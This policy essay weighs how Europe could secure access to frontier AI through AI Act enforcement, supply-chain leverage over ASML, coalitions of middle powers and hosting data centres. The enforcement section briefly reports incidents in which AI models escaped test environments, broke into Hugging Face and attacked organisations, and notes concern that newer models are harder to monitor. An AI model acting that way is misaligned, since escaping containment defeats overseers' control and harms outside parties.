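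Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

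The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them. Models that were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists the main powers:

| Power | What the Commission can do | Used on OpenAI or Anthropic by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Yes |
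| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Obtain access to the model and test it | No |
| Require measures (Article 93) | Tell the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model | No |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

The power to evaluate also gives European officials access that companies used to grant voluntarily. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how a developer must open its model to the Commission and how the Commission chooses outside experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But American export controls could block that access. Under the June order, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let the Commission's own testers use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5.

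The EU has meanwhile softened other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its technology laws. The AI part postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems inside regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

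The omnibus kept 2 August 2026 as the date when enforcement starts for general-purpose models. The rules it postponed mostly affect companies that build applications, many of them European, and those companies had lobbied hard for more time. The delay is therefore poor evidence that Brussels gave way to American model developers.

### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office received its powers during a run of security incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Tech Policy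 Press reported in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* that a Commission official still spoke of "constructive dialogue" with developers.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen explained them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including companies that had published no summary of their training data.

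In October the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on Euronews. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

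Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A fine would still be some way off, because the companies have a right to see the file and to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing.

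The companies did at least reply, which suggests that they still think the European market is worth the trouble. But getting replies is a modest achievement when the regulator can't easily check them. The Future Society and other groups made this point in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises. The Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, so the groups asked for staff and tools to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also called on the Commission to use its stronger powers, including removal from the market, where necessary.

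A legal dispute could limit what the Commission can punish. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A legal commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that the summer's incidents may fall under this exclusion because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could instead treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines support this broader reading of the Act, because they count a model's life cycle from the start of its main training run, but a court doesn't have to follow them.

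If the narrower reading prevails, Europe will have much less influence over how developers test their models. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before European rules applied to it, and those rules might never apply to a model the developer didn't sell in Europe.

### What leaving Europe would cost a developer

Juijn objected in Science|Business that a severe shortage of computing power would leave American providers little reason to stay in Europe and obey the AI Act. Anthropic's revenue allows a rough test of this. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's report on its stock-market filing, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), so Europe's share must have been smaller. The data company Sacra reports total revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and $33.2 billion for the first nine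 months of 2026, and estimates an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October. If Europe accounts for a sixth of that, which is only an assumption, Anthropic's European revenue is about $13 billion a year.

It would lose all of this only if the chips that served Europeans then stood idle. Let *R* be the revenue from Europe, *f* the fraction of it that the company could recover by selling the same capacity elsewhere, and *C* the yearly cost of following EU rules. Leaving pays if

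*R* × (1 − *f*) < *C*

If compliance costs $100 million a year and *R* is $13 billion, Anthropic would gain by leaving only if it could recover more than 99% of its European revenue elsewhere. That is hardly possible in an ordinary market. But in a shortage as severe as the one in *Europe 2031*, with Americans on a waiting list at the same price, it could recover all of that revenue (*f* = 1), and would then gain by leaving even if compliance cost little.

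Juijn's objection is therefore sound, but it depends on an extreme and lasting shortage. A developer that left for a year would lose customers to rivals that stayed, and some would not come back. It could instead keep selling to Europeans at a higher price, but the rules would still apply. Shortages also end, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $269 billion on computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Once that capacity is running, the company will need customers for it, and Europe is one of the few places with many customers who can pay.

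The objection also applies more to some companies than to others. Google sells advertising, phones and cloud services in Europe, and withdrawing its models wouldn't free those businesses from European regulators. Even Anthropic made about 47% of its 2025 sales through partners such as Amazon and Google, which would not want to lose a popular product in a market where they have invested heavily.

Developers are more likely to hold back particular products than to leave the market altogether, because holding back a product costs them far less. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Stricter rules can therefore reduce Europeans' access to the best models.

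The supporters' best reply is that complying would cost developers little relative to their revenue. Even $100 million a year would be little more than 0.1% of Anthropic's current revenue, and leading developers already do much of the work, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. Delay would cost more: on the same assumption about Europe's share, a month without any European sales would cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion. Developers will therefore probably resist a rule that holds up releases much harder than one that adds paperwork.

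A fine could be a weak penalty. Its ceiling depends on the previous year's turnover, so a fine on Anthropic in 2026 could reach only about $138 million. In 2027 the ceiling will rise above $1 billion, which is still small compared with the company's spending on computing power. Ordering a model off the market would hurt the company much more, but it would also cut off European hospitals and companies that use the model, as the US government did in June. The threat of removal is therefore hard to believe unless a model is plainly dangerous.

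### American threats over European digital rules

The US government can punish Europe for enforcing rules that American companies would otherwise accept. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose taxes, fines or regulations targeted American technology companies. In a joint trade statement that August, the United States said it would cap tariffs on most European goods at 15%. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, confirmed that it would not charge companies for using telecoms networks, and agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal.

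Four days later, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital rules he considered discriminatory. The threat to limit chip exports is especially serious for the AI Act. Europe could absorb a tariff on cars, though it would be costly, but it has no other source for most of its advanced AI chips.

The Commission kept enforcing its laws all the same. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for abuses in online advertising, and in December it fined Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The US trade representative then threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named Mistral as a possible target. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation into X, over sexualised images made with its AI tool Grok.

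So far, the EU has made concessions on trade while keeping and enforcing its digital laws. American pressure may still have affected decisions that outsiders can't see, such as how large a fine to impose or how long to wait before opening a case. The Commission has not yet fined an American AI developer under the AI Act, which would be the hardest test. It could answer new tariffs with the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU's law against economic pressure, but member states would first have to agree that the dispute was worth it.

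The policy writer Anton Leicht is pessimistic about relying on regulation. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his view, Europe could regulate foreign technology companies while few politicians elsewhere cared, and that time is over. Washington now treats control over American AI development as a strategic matter, which makes enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. Leicht thinks countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people use AI models.

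American politics may become less hostile, however. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters worried about AI and data centres. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU is renewing its push for global AI rules. But Congress can't quickly stop a president from threatening tariffs or export controls, and by August 2026 the AI Office was already enforcing the Act in the less friendly conditions before the election.

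Some Europeans even hope that the Act will attract American developers. After the June order, Austria reportedly urged the EU to explore bringing Anthropic to Europe, with stable law as part of the offer. The Recursive, a technology outlet, doubts that this would achieve much, because the company would still need American chips and cloud services. Washington could use either to put pressure on the company.

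### Whether other countries copy the rules

If many countries adopted similar rules, a developer could no longer escape them by leaving Europe. Similar rules are beginning to appear even in the United States. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and requires developers to deal with catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. A developer that complies with SB 53 has less extra work to do to comply with EU law, although the two laws define harm differently.

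The copying has been shallow among countries without a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. They looked for measures on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

Sixteen of the twenty had measures in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. The rest were mostly guidance, strategies and drafts. Three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait until somebody misuses a system before they can act. Most of the public bodies that evaluate models had no power to act on what they found.

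More demanding laws may follow. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the strictest duties for model providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are further along than several G7 members. But no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU yet legally required developers to evaluate their models. A company that left Europe to avoid that requirement could sell in Brazil, Chile or Kenya without having to meet it.

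## The case for supply-chain leverage, coalitions and international agreements

European rules can reach only companies that want to sell in Europe, but AI companies also get some of their most important supplies from Europe, Japan and South Korea. The last of the five strategies is to bargain with these supplies. Its main attraction is that the factories already exist, so governments wouldn't have to find hundreds of billions of euros or wait years for data centres to open. Chatham House, a London policy institute, advises countries to invest in one or two niches where they would be hard to replace, and to block foreign takeovers of the companies involved. They could then trade what they make or do in those niches for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. ASML is Europe's obvious candidate for this strategy.

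### ASML's monopoly

A chip factory makes circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto silicon, and light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. A laser creates the EUV light by hitting droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning them into a glowing plasma. Air and glass would absorb the light, so the machine keeps it in a vacuum and focuses it with Zeiss's mirrors instead of lenses.

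ASML's monopoly on EUV machines will probably last for some years. Nikon and Canon spent billions of dollars trying to build one and failed. According to Negele and colleagues, copying the laser alone would require finding and assembling 457,329 different parts. The Chinese company SiCarrier is reportedly working on a rival machine under the code name Mount Everest. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, prints fine layers in several passes with DUV machines, which takes longer and wastes more chips. Huawei reportedly produced only about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, whereas Chinese firms had imported about a million American ones the year before.

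### Dutch licences and American parts

The Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, has given way to American pressure over China more than once. In 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, it withdrew ASML's licence to export EUV machines to China. In 2023 it also restricted exports of the most advanced DUV machines, although China accounted for about a third of ASML's revenue. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, a commentary from IEP@BU at Bocconi University, recounts that American negotiators brought up American support for Ukraine. The Dutch got little help from the largest EU countries, which hoped to trade ASML's position for better treatment of their car industries.

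The United States can also act without the Dutch. An ASML division in San Diego develops and builds the light source for every EUV machine, and the Foreign Direct Product Rule lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban companies from selling advanced machines to Chinese chipmakers or servicing the ones they have. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt similar controls. If they didn't, the United States would claim control over any machine containing an American component, which would cover nearly everything ASML builds.

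Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel see an opportunity in this pressure. They argue that if Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep the machines out of China, Europe can ask for something in return. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* goes further and suggests that the Netherlands would gain leverage overnight just by signalling that its controls were conditional.

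Casteels (2026) answers in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that this confuses Europe with the Netherlands, which needs American customers, parts and goodwill far more than the United States needs Dutch consent. Less than 1% of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe. When Congress took up the MATCH Act, the Dutch government sent a delegation to lobby against it but made no threats. The bill still gives Poitiers and Schenk some support, because Washington would be unlikely to offer the Dutch 150 days if it could easily manage without them. The Netherlands probably could have asked for something in 2019 or 2023, but it would have needed the rest of the EU behind it.

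### How quickly a cut-off would hurt

If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, chipmakers could still print chips with the ones they have. They order and install new machines long before they need the output, so they might not lose much for a year or more. They would mainly lose growth, which matters a great deal in a market expanding so fast.

Withdrawing service would work faster, because the machines need regular maintenance and spare parts from ASML. But customers' own technicians and stocks of parts could probably keep most of them running for a while, whereas the American order of June 2026 cut Europeans off in one evening. A threat that takes months to hurt might deter Washington from rationing AI for years, but it couldn't have brought Claude Fable 5 back in June.

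A cut-off would also hurt Europe, because TSMC is ASML's largest customer and makes the processors that European data centres import. Negele and colleagues mention delaying TSMC's equipment or refusing to maintain it, but only as an extreme scenario that they don't recommend, partly because it could break American export law. Blackman, in *ASML's warning for Europe*, reports a similar caution that no region controls enough of the chip supply chain to steer events just by deciding who gets chips.

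The RAND Europe and Centre for Future Generations assessment concludes that Europe's levers give it only limited influence. Its reasons go beyond ASML's American parts:

- Europe depends on the United States for military security, cloud services and energy. Each side could therefore hurt the other badly, which discourages both from starting.
- Tighter controls on China could bring economic retaliation and speed up China's efforts to make its own machines.
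- Governments apply export rules unevenly. In the controversy over the Pegasus spyware, some authorities still granted export licences for banned tools.

Negele and colleagues still think these levers are worth having, and advise Europe to pursue access to AI through active diplomacy instead of relying on its alliance with the United States. The order of June 2026 has since given Europe a stronger reason to bargain, but it removed none of these obstacles.

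### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has a law that could turn some national levers into common ones. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when another country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Commission investigates, normally for up to four months.
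2. The member states' governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether the other country's conduct counts as coercion. This takes a qualified majority, meaning 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
3. The Commission tries to settle the matter through talks.
4. If the talks fail, the Commission can propose countermeasures, on which national representatives vote.

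The countermeasures can include tariffs, export limits, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment and intellectual property. The EU could therefore, in principle, restrict sales of lithography machines even though the Netherlands normally licenses them. No single government can veto these measures, unlike in EU foreign policy, where Hungary once held up an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine.

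The law would probably not have covered the June 2026 order, because Washington was worried about a security flaw in one company's model and wasn't trying to change European policy. President Trump's threat in August 2025 to limit chip exports to countries with digital rules he disliked fits the definition much better.

The EU did not use the instrument against the American tariffs of 2025. In January 2026, Trump threatened new tariffs over Greenland and President Macron called for using the instrument, but Trump withdrew the threat before the EU had to decide. The instrument may have contributed to his withdrawal, but too much else was happening to tell how much. Negele and colleagues blame the EU's hesitation on member states' differing economic interests, since a country that exports many cars to America has more to lose from a trade war than one that exports few. The vote that fails in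 *Europe 2031* is on using this instrument. Even with a majority, the first two steps could take six months.

### What the middle-power coalitions would do

The United States can pressure the Netherlands far more easily than it can pressure eight countries at once, so several writers want middle powers to pool their resources.

Juijn and colleagues propose a small group led by the Netherlands, Germany and France, which could act without waiting for all 27 EU members. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj builds on a list that Judith Dada published in *The Economist* after the June order. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) instead proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea develop their own alternatives for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical services, where buyers care more about who controls a system than about its price.

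The most ambitious plan is for a coalition to build its own frontier developer. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how it could do so, though Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, doesn't expect anybody to carry out the plan.

| Plan | Members | What they would contribute | What they would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juijn and colleagues | Netherlands, Germany, France, and countries like Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea | Talent, computing power and semiconductor bottlenecks | Access to frontier models, or safer and more reliable models |
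| guywj | Netherlands, Germany, UK, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea | ASML, German industrial data, British talent and security expertise, Norwegian and Canadian energy, Japanese chip equipment, Korean memory | Access to American frontier models |
| Brookings | Europe, Japan, South Korea and others | European money and customers, Japanese robotics, Korean memory and models | Their own alternatives for critical services |
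| Leicht | EU, Canada and Australia, with the UK, Japan and South Korea invited | About $500 billion over four years, researchers, data-centre sites and semiconductor supplies | American chips for training their own frontier model |

Supply-chain leverage and coalitions both rely on trading supplies for access to AI models. Nvidia's chips need Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory, so a coalition that controlled both could ask for access to the models that run on those chips. Juijn and colleagues also hope that such a coalition could mediate between the United States and China.

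Brookings argues against using these supplies as a threat, because that would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It expects American pressure even on a friendly coalition. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security relationships to keep countries from joining. Brookings recommends that members prepare by buying and storing chips jointly, keeping software easy to move between providers, and holding open-weight models in reserve. These measures would give members more time during a cut-off, but not access to the next frontier model.

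Others would offer Washington help instead. A report by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls for a broad coalition of democracies to outcompete authoritarian countries across the AI supply chain. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay published by the research group Forethought, advises middle powers to help the United States beat China and to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. If Washington refused, their only real alternative would be to side with China. A threat to do so would be hard to believe from European countries that rely on American troops and weapons, and carrying it out would make them dependent on China instead.

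Leicht would use the semiconductor supplies to protect his project. The new developer would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which he estimates would cost $275–300 billion to buy and house in data centres. If Washington blocked the sale, members would hold back lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory. Nvidia would suffer directly, giving it a strong reason to lobby for the coalition. The coalition's demand would also be small, since it would only want to keep buying chips. But it would be committing its best leverage to a project that might fail, and it couldn't use the same threat to get access to American models.

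### Whether the members would stay together

Leicht doubts that a coalition would hold, because each member could gain by leaving and the United States could make leaving more attractive. He asks whether the UK would turn down large American data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he says that his ideal coalition would include the UK, Japan and South Korea, but that these countries still feel fairly good about their relations with Washington. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Failure of Middle Power Concerts* supports his doubt, noting that Japan and South Korea repeatedly settled trade disputes with the United States separately instead of joining forces.

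The members would also be competing with one another, because they all need scarce American chips and many want the same American investment. Japan's Noetra project, which develops AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. EU countries compete over who will host data centres and whose companies will lead. A government that gets priority access to chips has less reason to risk it for the others.

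Even a united coalition would face retaliation in other areas. The United States could raise tariffs, share less intelligence or reduce its help for Ukraine, and no AI policy can protect Europe against that. Leicht is even more sceptical about using leverage to change how American companies develop AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he discusses a paper by the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI that sets out a policy of threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure so that middle powers can obtain safety concessions. He thinks the paper is honest about what such a policy would require, but that coalition members would have no way to back down and strong reasons to defect.

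Leicht's preferred alternative is to make American companies and US allies depend on each other. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, advise middle powers to concentrate on adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Leicht would also seek access agreements directly with AI developers, in exchange for hosting their data centres. He has less trust in agreements with the US government because it can bring unrelated disputes into the negotiations. A technology deal between the UK and the United States stalled in December 2025 after American negotiators raised British food standards. Mutual dependence may not last. Leicht, in *Forging a Pax Silica*, warns that the United States is trying to bring home the manufacturing it now needs from its allies, who might help it do so and then lose their importance.

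guywj accepts that ASML has so far brought Europe almost no leverage and has mostly attracted American pressure. But nobody has yet tried to pool the assets of several countries, and a bargaining coalition would cost far less than a new frontier developer. Defections could ruin both plans, so guywj would start with the cheaper one and use its institutions for the larger project if bargaining failed.

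This is a good argument about money, but a failed attempt could still harm the countries that took part. Washington might punish them, and the last ones to leave would probably get the worst separate deals. Pooling also doesn't free the members from American law, since the MATCH Act names Japan as well as the Netherlands.

The best way to discourage defection is to have members commit something they can't take back. Leicht would have them pay most of the money and hand over control of other resources at the start. Joint chip purchases, as Brookings suggests, would also reduce competition for supply, provided members agreed beforehand how to share the chips. A coalition formed only for leverage has no common fund, so it would need some other commitment, such as a treaty barring members from accepting exemptions that the others don't get.

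### Pax Silica, the Paris Call and the United Nations

Most of the possible members have already joined a different arrangement, Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of minerals, semiconductors, computing power and AI models, largely against China. According to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), Germany and the EU signed it in June 2026. France had at first opposed EU membership. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea.

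Pax Silica could become a place to negotiate access, but CEPA's *Pax Silica* describes its commitments as vague and its membership criteria as unclear. Pax Silica might also hinder a separate coalition. In August, Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter. According to Brookings, the letter would tell signatories that they can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a group of middle powers. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) warns that without a more structured relationship, Europe and the United States will drift into case-by-case bargaining in which one side holds most of the leverage.

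Agreements with more members mostly concern AI's risks. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. It is a political declaration, so signatories could ignore it without breaking the law, whereas the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is backed by fines.

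Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His call doesn't oblige any government to negotiate, and any treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. Leicht, writing before either initiative, saw no way that an American government would let other countries decide how it develops AI.

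Schwab and colleagues agree that middle powers acting alone can't write treaties that constrain frontier developers, but think these countries can build the systems those treaties would need, such as incident reporting. They also cite the view that voluntary commitments can gradually become common standards that companies treat almost like law. The Paris Call could start that process for its ten companies.

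Neither initiative promises anyone access to a model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate access guarantees separately, alongside open-weight models and pooled regional capability. Common safety standards might make such guarantees easier to get. Leicht expects Washington to share its most restricted models only with foreign organisations that meet strict requirements on cybersecurity and links to China. If governments agreed on those requirements in advance, a European hospital or grid operator would at least know how to qualify.

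## Would hosting data centres secure access to frontier models?

The case for a large build-out assumes that the United States would hesitate to cut Europe off if American companies ran much of their AI in European data centres. This assumes in turn that European governments could shut down or take over those data centres, that Washington would believe a threat to do so, and that Europe could turn the threat into a lasting promise of access. The Future Society, which mapped the arguments for a build-out in August 2026, considers it decisive whether hosting gives Europe leverage, and lists this among the questions that still need research.

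### Switching a data centre off and taking it over

A state generally has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, and nobody can move a data centre quickly. A European government could order the grid operator to disconnect one, and backup generators would only delay the shutdown. The government would need a legal ground and the owner would probably sue, but disconnecting the data centre is simple. In his debate with Kaltheuner, hosted by Jahangir, Negele called hosted computing power a "very strong bargaining chip" because Europe could in theory shut it down.

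Taking over a working AI service is much harder. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that a government with a claim to jurisdiction over a site doesn't necessarily control the infrastructure or data inside it. The operator may have its headquarters abroad, and its customers or another cloud company may run the machines. Officials who entered an American-owned site might find only chips and encrypted files, with the decryption keys held in California. The developer could also delete its files remotely before the officials arrived.

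To serve a closed model from Europe, a developer must copy the model's weights there. Barczentewicz, writing for ICLE, hopes Europe could bargain for this, with contractual and physical safeguards. He thinks this would give only partial protection, because the chips, software updates and operators would remain exposed to American orders. The Future Society says that developers, or the governments that license them, may refuse to place frontier weights in Europe if they fear spies could steal the weights.

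Shamir and Negele propose reducing that fear with better security. They recommend that strategic sites meet at least Security Level 3 on RAND's scale for protecting model weights, and hope this would also make Washington more willing to supply advanced chips. But protections that keep out Chinese spies would also keep out a European government that wanted to run a model against its developer's wishes. Europe could therefore probably deny American companies the use of its sites, but it couldn't count on keeping their models running without the companies' help.

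### What a power cut would cost each side

Suppose Europe reaches the 15% target in 2031, hosting 55 of the world's 373 gigawatts of AI capacity, and American companies own 40 of those 55. The totals come from Europe 2031's forecast, while the ownership split is only an illustration. If European governments cut the power to the American-owned sites, the world would lose 40/373, or about 11%, of its capacity. Europe would lose 40/55, or about 73%, of the capacity on its soil, along with every closed model that ran there.

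The American companies would suffer less. In the forecast, the United States would have about 60% of world capacity, or 224 gigawatts. If American companies owned all of that, plus the 40 gigawatts in Europe and nothing elsewhere, losing the European share would cut their capacity by 15%. World capacity is forecast to be growing by about 25% a year by then, so 40 gigawatts is roughly six months of growth. Losing it would badly hurt a developer in a close race, but the industry could recover.

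| Case | Capacity American companies lose | Share of world total | Share of European capacity switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 55 GW American-owned | 40 GW | 11% | 73% |
| All 55 GW American-owned | 55 GW | 15% | 100% |
| 20 of 55 GW American-owned | 20 GW | 5% | 36% |
| 40 of 55 GW American-owned, with 22 GW idle in the United States | 18 GW | 5% | 73% |
| 40 of 55 GW rented from European owners, who then reuse the chips | 40 GW | 11% | None |
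| No build-out, 15 of 21 GW American-owned | 15 GW | 4% | 71% |

More American ownership makes the threat larger but also more expensive to carry out. The European Data Centre Association expects €176 billion of investment in European data centres between 2026 and 2031, and its secretary general told Techzine that by far the largest share comes from American companies. SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* found that large American technology companies and co-location firms, which rent out data-centre space, dominate the list of companies with the most upcoming sites.

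In the example where American companies own 40 of the 55 gigawatts, European owners would have 27% of the capacity, which may be optimistic. European providers now supply about 15% of Europe's market for cloud and AI computing, and the Commission wants them to supply 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. Market share isn't the same as ownership of capacity, but the comparison suggests that American companies might own more than 40 gigawatts.

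Spare capacity elsewhere would weaken the threat. If a tenth of the capacity in the United States stood idle, American companies could move more than half of the lost work there. In a severe shortage they would have no idle capacity to use, and ICLE notes that the largest buyers have already reserved much of the rental market through multi-year deals. But a developer can move chips from research to serving customers. It could also send its next chips to other host countries. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects announced in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil.

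Hosting would therefore give Europe the most leverage during a shortage, as advocates of the build-out argue. But a shortage is also when the US government would have the strongest reason to keep computing power for Americans.

### Whether Washington would believe the threat

How much Europe would lose by cutting power to the data centres depends on how much AI access Washington had already taken away. Suppose 30 of the 40 American-owned gigawatts serve Europeans and the other 10 serve customers elsewhere. If Washington cut Europeans off completely, the owners could use all 40 to serve customers elsewhere. Europe could then deny them all 40 gigawatts by switching the sites off. It would lose no AI service it still had, so Washington would have good reason to believe the threat.

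If Washington only halved Europe's use, 15 gigawatts would become available to others. If European governments then cut the power, the American companies would lose those 15 gigawatts and the 10 already serving customers elsewhere, about 7% of the world total. But Europeans would also lose the 15 gigawatts still serving them. To protest against rationing, a government would have to switch off the AI its hospitals still had, and Washington could reasonably doubt that it would. Hosting deters a complete cut-off much better than it deters rationing.

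In Europe 2031's scenario, the 2029 rule rations access by capping how much of each American provider's total inference Europe and the rest of its tier may use. Hosting more of a provider's machines would therefore not by itself raise Europe's allocation. An American-owned data centre near Paris might run on French electricity while serving mostly customers in the United States.

Frederike Kaltheuner argues that this episode undermines the paper's own remedy. In the story, Washington makes a routine executive decision about a scarce resource, without breaking a treaty or setting out to punish Europe. She thinks no legal guarantee could prevent such a decision, and that a guarantee is worthless if it lasts only while it requires no sacrifice from Washington.

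The Europe in the story never built the leverage the paper recommends and has no access agreement, so the episode can't show how Washington would treat a Europe with 15%. It does show why a promise of access made in calmer times might fail, since a shortage makes the promise more valuable to Europe and harder for the United States to keep.

In the debate with Negele, Kaltheuner also compared the plan to Europe's earlier belief that Russia would avoid a conflict because it earned so much from selling Europe energy. She thinks the current American administration has likewise made decisions that hurt its own economy. Barczentewicz expects coercion by an ally to be easier to reverse, but that would probably make a cut-off shorter, not less likely.

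Juijn defends cutting power to the data centres only as a last resort, and the arithmetic supports him if the loss of access to frontier models is complete and lasting. In Schaefer's article, Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe warned that spending public money on partnerships with American companies would create "a false sense of security". His warning applies better to smaller disputes. In June 2026, for example, hardly any government would have shut down dozens of data centres to get Claude Fable 5 back while Claude Opus 4.8 was still available.

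European governments would also have to act together. Even France, the largest host in the default forecast, could switch off at most about 2% of world capacity by itself. It would face American retaliation alone, perhaps including restrictions on the cloud services that French companies use every day. Norway, another large host, isn't in the EU and wouldn't have to join an EU countermeasure. Towns that had come to rely on a data centre's taxes would lobby against closing it.

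Europe could probably carry out the threat only once, because American companies would be reluctant to build there again after a shutdown. A government would therefore want to save a shutdown for something worse than a delayed model release.

### Turning the threat into a guarantee

Even if the US government believed the threat, Europe would need someone to sign a guarantee and keep it. An American company can promise not to withdraw its models for commercial reasons, but it can't promise to disobey an export order. The US government can promise not to issue such an order, but a later administration might issue one anyway. Europe would therefore need to be able to punish a broken promise years after it was made.

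The US government could weaken that ability by withholding new chips. If Europe stayed at 55 gigawatts while the world total kept growing by 25% a year, Europe's share would fall from 15% to about 9% in two years. Its chips would also age, and replacing them would require American approval.

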